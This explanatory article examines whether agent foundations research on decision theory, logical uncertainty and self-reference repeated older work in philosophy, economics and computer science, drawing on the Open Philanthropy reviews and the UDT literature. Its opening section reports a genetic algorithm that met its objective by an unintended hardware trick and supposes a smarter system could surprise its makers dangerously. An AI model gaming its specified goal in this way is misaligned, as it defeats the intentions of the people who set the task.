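# Did agent foundations research reinvent existing academic results?

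## What is agent foundations research, and what would count as reinventing something?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research, which tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want without causing harm. Researchers in the field use mathematics and philosophy to study idealized agents, meaning reasoners and decision-makers described without the engineering details of any particular machine. Much of the work began on the internet forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that dates from 2000. Critics say that much of it repeats older results from philosophy, economics, logic, statistics and computer science, often without citing them. Defenders answer that the researchers were asking different questions. Who is right depends partly on what the researchers were trying to do and partly on what "reinvented"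 means.

The research began before it was called "agent foundations". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced an overview paper and six supporting papers, on topics from decision theory to "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the overview "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to help readers distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting in parallel. At that point the phrase covered everything in the first agenda, including how to make systems tolerate human error and how to teach them values. The largest part of that agenda was called "highly reliable agent designs", and the Issawiki entry *Agent foundations* suggests that some people now use "agent foundations" for that part alone. Almost all the disputes over reinvention are about that part.

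### Why study idealized agents?

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) begin by arguing that a system's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. They describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was meant to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. If a simple search can surprise its makers like this, they argue, a machine more intelligent than its makers can do so far more dangerously. They therefore want to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second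 has to wait until such systems exist, but they think theorists can begin on the first now.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies, then work backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the whole tree, but the ideal solution gives programmers the concepts they need to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein hope to provide such concepts for intelligence in general. They concede that engineers have often built things first and found the theory afterwards. They claim only that some of the theory must come first where a mistake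 can kill people.

They also required each problem to be open to progress now, specific to safety, too risky to hand over to AI systems, and "uncrowded", meaning that few people were already working on it. They left out program verification, for example, because an active community already studied it, although they thought it was important. The agenda therefore rests in part on a judgement about what other fields had done, and a precedent they missed would count against that judgement as well as their citations.

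For years, it was unclear how a theory of ideal agents would make a real system safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the published and informal answers into four arguments. The most modest, "incidental utility", holds that the research teaches something useful for safety, whether or not other research would teach more. "Deconfusion" holds that people don't yet understand notions such as agency and counterfactual reasoning well enough to build safe AI, just as nobody could have sent a rocket to the Moon before calculus was invented. Under "precise specification", the goal is a theory exact enough for engineers to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. Under "prediction", the goal is a theory exact enough to forecast roughly how any agent will behave, including one whose inner workings nobody can read. They found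 no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although John Wentworth, a safety researcher, did.

The objections they collected are mostly about usefulness. Rohin Shah doubted that theories of rationality would ever be precise enough to build further layers of theory on. Daniel Dewey argued that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, is very close in spirit to MIRI's work and does not seem to have helped anyone with a real AI system. Neither objection concerns originality, since a theorem's usefulness to a safety engineer doesn't depend on whether it is new.

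Five strands of the research matter here. In decision theory, researchers study how an agent should choose, especially when others can predict its choice or run copies of it. In work on self-reference, they study how an agent could trust a successor that reasons as it does, given Gödel's proof that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Research on limited reasoning is about uncertainty that more thinking would remove, like that of a person who knows every part of a machine but cannot tell where a ball dropped into it will come out. Research on embedded agency is about agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on. Research on abstraction is about when a system of many small parts has a short description that a reasoner can rely on, as "diamond" describes a great many carbon atoms.

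### Expected utility, policies and Newcomb's problem

Nearly all of this starts from the standard account of rational choice. An agent has probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for how likely it thinks each state of the world is, and utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the probability of the state *s* in which it would bring it:

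EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, and someone going for a walk assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 8 to carrying one in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

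The 0.3 is her prior, the probability she holds before some piece of evidence comes in. Updating means revising it in the light of that evidence, normally by Bayes's rule:

P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast)

If the forecast is right 80 percent of the time in wet and dry weather alike, a forecast of rain raises her probability of rain to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. A forecast of dry weather lowers it to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. After a dry forecast, leaving the umbrella is worth about 9, and she should leave it.

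A policy is a rule that specifies an act for each possible observation. With two forecasts and two acts there are four policies, and she can compare them *ex ante*, before she sees the forecast. "Take it if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" scores 0.38 × 8 + 0.56 × 10 = 8.64. Always taking the umbrella scores 8, never taking it scores 7, and leaving it if the forecast is rain but otherwise taking it scores 6.36. In a problem like this one, the best policy leads to the same acts as waiting for the forecast, updating and then choosing. The two methods can give different results when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do. For such cases Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent carries out the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has since observed.

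Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice in the presence of a predictor. William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take only that box.

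Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. It replaces P(*s*) in the formula with P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. If utility equals dollars, a player who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while one who takes both can expect 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 percent.

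Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The player's choice cannot change whether the million is already in the closed box. If *p* is the probability that it is there, taking the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends taking both. Yet players who follow CDT will usually get 1,000 dollars, while those who follow EDT will usually get a million.

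Philosophers had been arguing about this for 45 years when MIRI published its agenda. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged the earlier work, tracing the study of decisions from Pascal through the statistician Abraham Wald to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey, David Lewis and James Joyce. They objected that none of this literature gave a procedure a program could follow. A deterministic program will perform exactly one act, so to compare its options it must work out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do.

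They illustrated the difficulty with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither copy can affect the other, so an agent that reasons causally would defect, a conclusion for which they cited a 1979 paper by Lewis. But the copies are bound to do the same thing, and it seems odd to ignore that. It is also unclear how the program should treat a copy that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches it only 98 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares later offered functional decision theory (FDT) as an answer. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, wherever that function is computed.

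According to Rice and Manheim, work on decision theory in philosophy departments mostly compares CDT with EDT, while the safety researchers concentrated on FDT, and no academic discipline has adopted or fully evaluated the wider programme. Because there are few outside assessments, anyone who wants to test a claim of reinvention has to compare the works directly.

### What "reinvented" could mean

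The word "reinventing" combines four questions. Did the proposed precedent come first? Is it formally the same as the later work, or do the two only partly overlap? Did the later authors know of it and cite it, and if so, when? If they didn't know of it, what was lost as a result?

Publication dates are usually easy to compare, but not always. MIRI's overview appeared in 2014, took its present title in 2016 and was due to appear in a Springer anthology in 2017, so whether a 2015 result came before it depends on which version one counts.

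Researchers reinvent something when they arrive at substantially the same idea or result as earlier work without drawing on it. Similarity comes in degrees. In the strongest case, a change of notation turns the old theorem into the new one. More often, researchers adopt an earlier definition and ask a further question about it, or reach a similar informal claim through different mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein credited Haim Gaifman's 1964 work with the standard account of how to assign probabilities to sentences of logic without contradiction, then asked how a reasoner with limited computing power could approximate such an assignment. Their project overlaps with Gaifman's, but they acknowledged his work, so it would be strange to call theirs reinvention.

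Whether authors knew of a precedent is harder to establish than whether they cited it. A missing citation may reflect ignorance or carelessness. A citation that first appears in a later version may mean that somebody pointed out the precedent in between, so the date of the citation matters too. Reinventing a result can duplicate years of work or repeat an error that the older literature had already corrected, but it may do little harm if the idea was quicker to work out afresh than to look up.

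A well-known case from medicine shows how the answers can differ. The nutrition researcher Mary Tai wanted to measure the area under a curve of blood sugar plotted against time. Tai (1994), in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, proposed cutting the area into narrow strips, each made of a rectangle with a triangle on top, and adding them up. She called the method "Tai's Model". A strip of width *h* whose sides have heights *y*₁ and *y*₂ then has the area

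*h* × *y*₁ + ½ × *h* × (*y*₂ − *y*₁) = ½ × *h* × (*y*₁ + *y*₂)

which is the area of a trapezoid. Her model is the trapezoidal rule, which every calculus course covers and which Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. The precedent is earlier by two thousand years, and the formula is the same. When readers wrote to the journal, *Diabetes Care*, to point this out, Tai replied that she had worked the method out independently in 1981 and that the concept behind it was common sense. Neither the journal's reviewers nor its editors had noted the connection.

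So three of the answers count against Tai, though her not knowing the rule did little harm. The formula was correct, and colleagues who already used it had asked her to publish it so that they could cite it. But not knowing the rule did weaken her check of its accuracy. She compared her results with areas measured from a graph and reported agreement to within 0.4 percent. One of the letters objected that she had measured the true area by counting squares under the curve, which is itself an approximation. A calculus textbook would have given her a formula for the rule's largest possible error.

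## Who has made the charge, and what did they say?

Critics of agent foundations have made at least four complaints: that an idea is old, that the researchers who presented it failed to cite the people who had it first, that they handled it less rigorously than those people did, and that it is wrong. One complaint can be true without the others. The formula in Tai's Model, for example, was old but correct. Readers who wrote to *Diabetes Care* about it could point to the same formula in any calculus textbook, but critics of agent foundations have seldom been so exact.

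### Muehlhauser and Quine, 2011

The complaint is older than MIRI's research agenda. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who went on to run MIRI, told LessWrong readers that their usual positions in philosophy had been standard for half a century in the naturalist movement associated with W. V. Quine. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, held that philosophy is continuous with science. Like LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, he was a reductionist, rejected libertarian free will, and preferred to dissolve or restate traditional questions rather than answer them as posed. Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of a central repository of philosophy in this style. Muehlhauser replied with a list of philosophers who wrote it, including Stephen Stich and the Churchlands, and said there were hundreds more.

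Muehlhauser claimed that the ideas were old and that LessWrong had reached them with little contact with Quine's tradition. He suggested that it spoke well of LessWrong's methods that people there had got so much right on their own. He advised most readers not to bother with Quine, but he wanted them to stop dismissing academic philosophers, who might have more to offer. Yudkowsky was not impressed that Quineans also thought the world was made of atoms, and he asked for a specific example of something valuable that the philosophers had done and LessWrong had not already covered.

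It is also fair to ask this of anyone who alleges reinvention. Quine is a precedent for an outlook, and one cannot compare an outlook with a theorem line by line. Muehlhauser was also writing about LessWrong's philosophy in general, three years before MIRI published its agenda, so his argument has little bearing on whether the later mathematics was new.

### The Open Philanthropy reviews, 2016

Much better evidence comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI in 2016. At its request, MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more thinking would remove. The fifth concerned how a computer system reasons about its own proofs. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and four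 of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers also reviewed the work.

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers, without the reviewers' names, as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewers had to say who else was pursuing similar questions, what the paper added to existing knowledge, and whether it drew on the most important prior work. They answered under separate headings, which makes it fairly easy to tell the complaints apart.

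Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got the most favourable review. They had built a tool, inside a program that checks mathematical proofs, for reasoning about that program's own proofs. A piece of software might use such a tool to vet its next version, which would then vet the one after that. Because of Gödel's theorem, each level of checking has to assume slightly more than the level it checks. Here, each level assumes the existence of one more "inaccessible cardinal", a kind of enormous infinite set. The reviewer called the need for such levels "folklore" in the field and noted that Bruno Barras had already used inaccessible cardinals in this way in 2010. But the reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported any chosen number of levels in a general-purpose logic, and thought Fallenstein and Kumar had built properly on prior work, some of which one of them had helped to do. The reviewer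 estimated that perhaps 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project at once.

The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as a computer runs longer. One outside reviewer knew of nobody doing anything quite like it, and thought the closest work in spirit was research from the 1960s on "language identification in the limit", which asks whether a learner who sees more and more examples of a language will eventually settle on the right description of it. As a journal referee, this reviewer would have asked for a comparison with the work of E. Mark Gold, who began the subject. The other outside reviewer said that several people studied similar questions and named an uncited line of research in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be.

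The reviewers complained of missing comparisons, but neither said that the paper's theorem was already in those literatures. They complained more about usefulness. The algorithm's running time grows as an exponential of an exponential, and one reviewer strongly suspected that anyone who stopped it early couldn't tell how far its answer was from the final one. The other wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier constructions did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness.

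The most specific charge about prior work concerned the third paper, by Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. They imagined a forecaster who picks among the predictions of several experts but learns the outcomes late. If the outcome of round *n* arrives after a delay of about e^*n* rounds, then by round *T* the forecaster has seen only about log *T* outcomes, and no method can be sure of keeping up with the best expert. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore argued for a weaker guarantee, that the forecaster's losses would approach those of an ideal expert if the pool contained one and the penalty for error had a certain shape.

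An outside reviewer listed nine works on learning from delayed feedback, only some of which the authors had cited. The reviewer said they had missed a 2015 paper by Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi, and had cited a 2013 paper by Pooria Joulani and colleagues but misreported it as applying only when delays have an upper limit. Its first theorem covers delays that grow without limit, and gives a useful guarantee as long as they grow more slowly than time. The reviewer thought the authors should have used the existing framework instead of reintroducing it with unclear notation, and also found gaps in the proofs. Yet the same reviewer wrote that the impossibility result, though trivial, and the positive result were both new to the literature.

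The other outside reviewer believed that this was the only paper on unbounded delays, so it had no prior work to build on. This reviewer still judged that the paper added "very little" and that a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The two reviewers thus disagreed about whether a relevant literature existed. The first is more credible on this point because they named a theorem that anyone can look up.

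One of the funder's advisers wrote that the result was not very surprising, because it was already known that a learner with a correct model in its pool does not suffer from seeing an unrepresentative selection of outcomes. The adviser thought the proof looked more complicated than the standard approach, but could not tell how much of this came from "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature" and how much from the unusually strong kind of convergence the authors wanted.

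### Soares's reply

Soares, then MIRI's executive director and a co-author of two of the three papers, accepted much of this criticism in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He said that his paper on delays differed from standard work in subtle ways that mattered to MIRI, but admitted that its notation was odder than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield". He agreed that its algorithm was easy to come up with and not a large addition to knowledge.

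He gave a more substantial answer to the suggestion that a standard method, the exponentially weighted average, would have worked. This method weights each expert's forecast according to that expert's record so far. The paper contains an example designed to make it fail. The rounds come in longer and longer runs, and a single fair coin flip decides the outcome of every round in a run. The forecaster learns nothing until the run is over. Before each run the right forecast is 50 percent. But after a long run of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the method relies heavily on that expert in the next run, which is just as likely to be tails. According to Soares, gradually reducing the weight given to old results doesn't fix the problem.

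If that is right, the older work overlapped with MIRI's problem but did not solve it, and the reviewer was wrong to think the standard algorithm might be enough. The misreading of Joulani and colleagues would still be an error, and Soares did not discuss it.

Before the reviews came in, Soares also wrote down what he expected them to say. He predicted that a few reviewers would dislike *Inductive Coherence* because of some "pet peeve", such as its failure to cite the right related work. He thought it likely that people would complain that the paper on delays neglected obvious simplifications, and he conceded that they would be correct. He explained that MIRI cared about the problem for different reasons, and that most of the simplifications would have broken the link with the question MIRI was really asking. Reviewers made both complaints, which may still be valid even though he predicted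 them. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, apart from typos. The first outside reviewer said that the proofs as written did not establish the result, though they could probably be repaired, and Taylor then published clarifications.

His main defence was that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was compelling by itself. The first showed how to respect logical relations between statements and the second showed how to learn from patterns in them, but the simple methods for each proved hard to combine. Trying to combine them led to a more general result, logical induction, which the outside reviewers did not see. He had also expected the reviewers to be more impressed by a paper on a problem in game theory that was not among the five.

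Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a notable exception. It compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and it gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. In a post about the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable. The reviewers found uncited literature, one misreported result and some loose proofs, but none of them identified an earlier publication containing a main result of any of the three papers, so citing the episode as proof of reinvention overstates what the reviewers found.

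### Lewis on deferring to experts, 2017

Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, made a broader argument. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) held that on almost any question people should adopt the balance of opinion among their equals and betters, and give their own impressions no more weight than those of any other equally competent person. He wrote that an outsider who thinks the experts have overlooked a powerful consideration is usually mistaken. The experts may know about it and find it too weak to discuss, or "it is already in the literature (but you haven't seen it)". The natural test is to publish the idea and see whether the experts change their minds.

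Lewis applied this to LessWrong in the online discussion that followed. He traced its approach to philosophy back to Quine and, before him, to the logical positivists of a century ago. He added that its arguments were not very sophisticated, often repeated existing literature, and seldom addressed objections.

Muehlhauser had cited Quine to reassure his readers that a respected philosopher had taken a similar approach, but Lewis used the same precedent to argue that philosophers had already considered it. If they had known similar ideas for decades and most had not been persuaded, ignorance could not explain their disagreement with LessWrong. Lewis therefore saw the age of the ideas as a reason to suspect that they were wrong. One defender objected that the resemblance was loose, since Quine and the positivists shared only vague attitudes with the writers in question. The defender thought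 a better comparison would be with philosophers who reason in terms of probability theory and software.

Lewis made a different complaint about MIRI's decision theory. He pointed out that no leading decision theorist was hailing it as a breakthrough, although many had come across it. He reported that the philosopher David Chalmers had expressed disappointment that nobody had made the theory rigorous, and that a decision theorist he knew considered the work a bit sloppy. All of this is second-hand, and Lewis said that he was not a decision theorist and had not gone into the details. He named no earlier theory that MIRI had repeated, so there is no specific claim of reinvention to check. It is also unclear how much the experts' silence matters, since specialists who have only glanced at a theory may say nothing about it whether it is good or bad. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz later reviewed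 functional decision theory critically and in detail in a referee report.

### Lists of reinvented ideas

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked others to name ideas that the site had reinvented. Someone in the neighbouring effective altruism community proposed a public database that would pair each of the community's concepts with its academic counterpart. Critics who use this format have to be specific, and some of the pairings are easy to check.

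One concerned "conservation of expected evidence", LessWrong's name for the principle that nobody can expect, on average, to change their mind in a particular direction. A contributor identified it with the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E* that may or may not turn up, the law gives

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

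The walker with the umbrella obeys this law. Her two revised probabilities of rain, weighted by how likely each forecast is, average 0.3, the probability she started with. The mathematics is the same. The contributor added that the original LessWrong post did not mention the law. Another participant doubted that this was reinvention, because LessWrong's writers surely knew ordinary probability theory and had only renamed part of it. If so, they had left an old idea uncited but had not spent effort rediscovering it.

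Only one entry concerned agent foundations directly. It paired updateless decision theory (UDT) with "resolute choice", the view that it can be rational to carry out an earlier plan that one would not now choose afresh. Wei Dai, whose theory UDT is, has debated its precedents with critics. The entry also paired logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory, with the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's version of causal decision theory. The contributor added that it was not entirely clear how either of the newer theories was formally specified, and that people seemed to use "UDT" in several senses. This ambiguity makes reinvention harder to prove, because a critic can recognize a familiar idea in a loosely specified theory but must settle which version is meant before showing that it is formally the same as an older one.

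## Was updateless decision theory already known in philosophy and economics?

Wei Dai published two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), six months apart. The closest precedent in philosophy matches the second version better. The contributor who paired UDT with resolute choice did not specify which version they meant.

### Dai's theory and its repair

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of 13 August 2009, Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S knows its own source code. It receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and must return a string Y. Dai treated the universe as a program that runs S as one of its parts. S may not know which program that is, so it starts with probabilities for many candidates and utilities for the ways each might run. For each possible Y, S estimates how all these programs would run if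 it returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

An agent built like this never updates, which would mean using X to rule out programs and raise the probabilities of the rest. It uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and it can ignore any program that would run the same way whatever the agent returned. Usually the result is the same as if it had updated. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white and must give the probability that the next ball is red. The best policy is to give 5/10 at first and 4/9 after drawing one red ball, the same probabilities you get from Bayes's rule.

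Updateless decision theory is also unusual in that the agent treats its choice as fixing the output of S wherever S runs, and the output of any differently written program that must give the same answer. Dai called these effects "logical consequences". He assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" module to estimate them, and said that how to reason under such uncertainty was an open problem.

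In February 2010 Dai repaired a flaw in the theory. The original agent chooses its output for one input at a time, and that can leave it unable to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone copies the agent, tells each copy its number, 1 or 2, and gives both a prize only if one presses button A and the other presses B. Each copy wants to do whatever the other doesn't, but nothing in the original procedure settles which of them will press A. In the repaired version, which Dai's readers call UDT1.1, the agent begins by comparing complete mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping *f* as

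EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where *E* is one way the programs might run, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is how likely the mathematical intuition makes *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best mapping and then does whatever that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. "Press A if you are 1 and B if you are 2" wins the prize. A mapping of this kind is a policy, so the repaired agent carries out the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior.

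### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong earlier in 2009. A very reliable predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin. Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for 100 dollars. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the 100 dollars on tails. The agent is hearing about the arrangement for the first time.

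If utility equals dollars and Omega never errs, the policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

The policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars *ex ante* and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an agent that follows UDT pays. An agent that updates first, whether it follows CDT or EDT, gives tails a probability of 1, sees that paying would lose 100 dollars and bring in nothing, and refuses. If Omega is imperfect and predicts correctly with probability *q* whichever policy the agent has, paying is still the better policy as long as *q* is above 0.505. Dai's own program swaps heads and tails and gives the agent 100 dollars to begin with, but the gap between the two policies is still 4,950 dollars.

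The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation. The two methods agree in the umbrella problem because each term depends only on what the walker does after that observation. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, and she loses nothing by waiting for the forecast before she decides. The methods disagree in counterfactual mugging because the heads term, 10,000 dollars or nothing, depends on what the agent would do on tails. Maximizing the tails term alone makes the heads term zero, which lowers the sum.

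### Planning in economics, from Strotz to McClennen

Philosophers discuss such conflicts under the name "dynamic consistency". Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines it as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if someone sure of following it could rationally choose it in advance, and implementable if at each step she could rationally do what it prescribes. For an agent that updates and then maximizes expected utility, paying Omega is choosable before the toss but not implementable after tails.

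Economists had worried about this since 1956, when Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time. His consistent planner predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. If she heard of Omega's offer before the toss, she would foresee that she would refuse on tails, and so rule out paying. She would give up to 4,950 dollars for a device that forced her to pay. Strotz saw that the best plan and the later choice can conflict, but his planner resolves the conflict in the opposite way to Dai's agent. According to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997), Strotz suggested that nobody could keep to the original plan without such a device.

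Mark Machina in 1989 and Edward McClennen in 1990 defended people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, arguing that they could let events that might have happened but didn't affect their decisions. As Wakker explains, someone who maximizes expected utility can ignore such events, because expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each event. Someone with other preferences may not be able to. Machina's example was a mother with one treat that she can't divide, who would be equally happy for her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin to have it. To be fair to them, she would rather toss a coin than choose. Expected utility theory does not allow this preference if the only outcomes are who gets the treat, since a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss, on the ground that his mother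 prefers tossing to choosing. She refuses because he has already had his chance, so her decision depends on a chance that is now over.

Resolute choice generalizes the mother's attitude. On Wakker's account, a resolute chooser starts by listing every strategy open to her. She works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each one, picks the best by her original preferences, and follows it to the end. This is very close to the repaired UDT. Wakker also argued that what a resolute chooser should do now can depend on what she would have done in circumstances that never arose.

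Wakker's example involves someone who gives extra weight to certainty. An event E has a probability of one half, and whether or not it occurs, she can choose between 40 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. She most prefers the plan of taking the 40 dollars in both cases, since the money is then guaranteed. That plan scores 25.7 on a scale that Wakker took from experimental work on risk. Now suppose E occurs. If she would have taken the 40 dollars if E had not occurred, taking it is better for her now, by 25.7 to 23.9. If she would have gambled, gambling is better now, by 24.2 to 23.9. Other economists dealt with this dependence by holding the unrealized choice fixed. Wakker let it vary, so that she always follows the best available plan. He did not claim that resolute choice was right, and he told readers who disliked the consequences to blame resolute choice.

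So twelve years before Dai's post, economists had a procedure for choosing the best strategy in advance and sticking to it, and one of them had argued that counterfactual decisions matter. But resolute choice differs from UDT in at least two ways. First, it doesn't specify how to rank the strategies. Suppose a resolute chooser judges each strategy by its worst outcome. Paying Omega might lose her 100 dollars and refusing can't lose her anything, so she plans to refuse and sticks to that plan, whereas an agent that follows UDT would pay. Resolute choice gives UDT's answer only if she also ranks strategies by expected utility under her prior, which is the assumption that Machina and McClennen wanted to do without.

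The other difference is that McClennen's chooser needs to have made a plan. Omega explains its offer after the coin has landed, so she may have no earlier plan to keep. Dai's agent doesn't need one, because it works out which policy its prior favours when it chooses. One could say she is bound by the plan she would have made if asked, but that adds to McClennen's view.

### The absent-minded driver

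In another problem from economics, an agent's plan and later choice seem to conflict even though the agent maximizes expected utility and nobody predicts what the agent will do. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published it in 1997. A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

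He cannot plan to drive past the first exit and take the second, because he won't be able to tell them apart. He can only choose a probability *p* of driving on, to use at every exit he reaches. The plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. It is then worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On this plan he always reaches the first and reaches the second two times in three, so he might reason that he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If he works out the value of each *p* again with these odds, he gets

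0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. Changing to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, although he has learned only that he has reached an exit, which he always knew he would.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry objected in the same year that the driver can change only what he does at his current exit. If he assumes that he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, driving on now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to abandon the plan, though no strong reason to keep to it.

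An agent that follows UDT avoids this difficulty. It receives the same input at both exits, so a single output decides what it does at both, and if it is allowed to return a probability, it returns 2/3. In one respect, this case resembles UDT more closely than resolute choice does, since the driver's one decision takes effect in two places, much as the output of Dai's algorithm takes effect wherever the algorithm runs. But Piccione and Rubinstein were posing a problem about memory. Planning in advance was one of several ways to handle it, and they didn't offer it as a general theory of choice.

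Dai knew of this literature soon after he proposed UDT. He wrote a LessWrong post about the absent-minded driver problem in September 2009, and he later recalled that the post referred to a 1997 paper that contained an idea similar to updatelessness, though its authors didn't like the idea.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The closest precedent is *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) by the philosopher Christopher Meacham. It replies to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described agents who end up in disaster by following standard decision theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any one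 piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's loss of Eden on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after some number of pieces, they argued, she would do so and stay in Eden. Meacham replied that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that her success doesn't excuse the theory's advice to an Eve who can't. That defense of the theory would work only if no rule could save an Eve who can't bind herself, and he constructed a rule that does.

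The rule is to do what one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. Meacham defined a comprehensive strategy, CS, as a function that picks an act for every decision problem an agent might face. He gave its "cohesive expected utility" as

CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) × *iu*(*w*)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *iu* stands for the agent's initial utilities, and *ic*(*w* : CS) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows CS. Cohesive decision theory requires her to find the strategy that scores highest and perform the act it picks out for her present problem.

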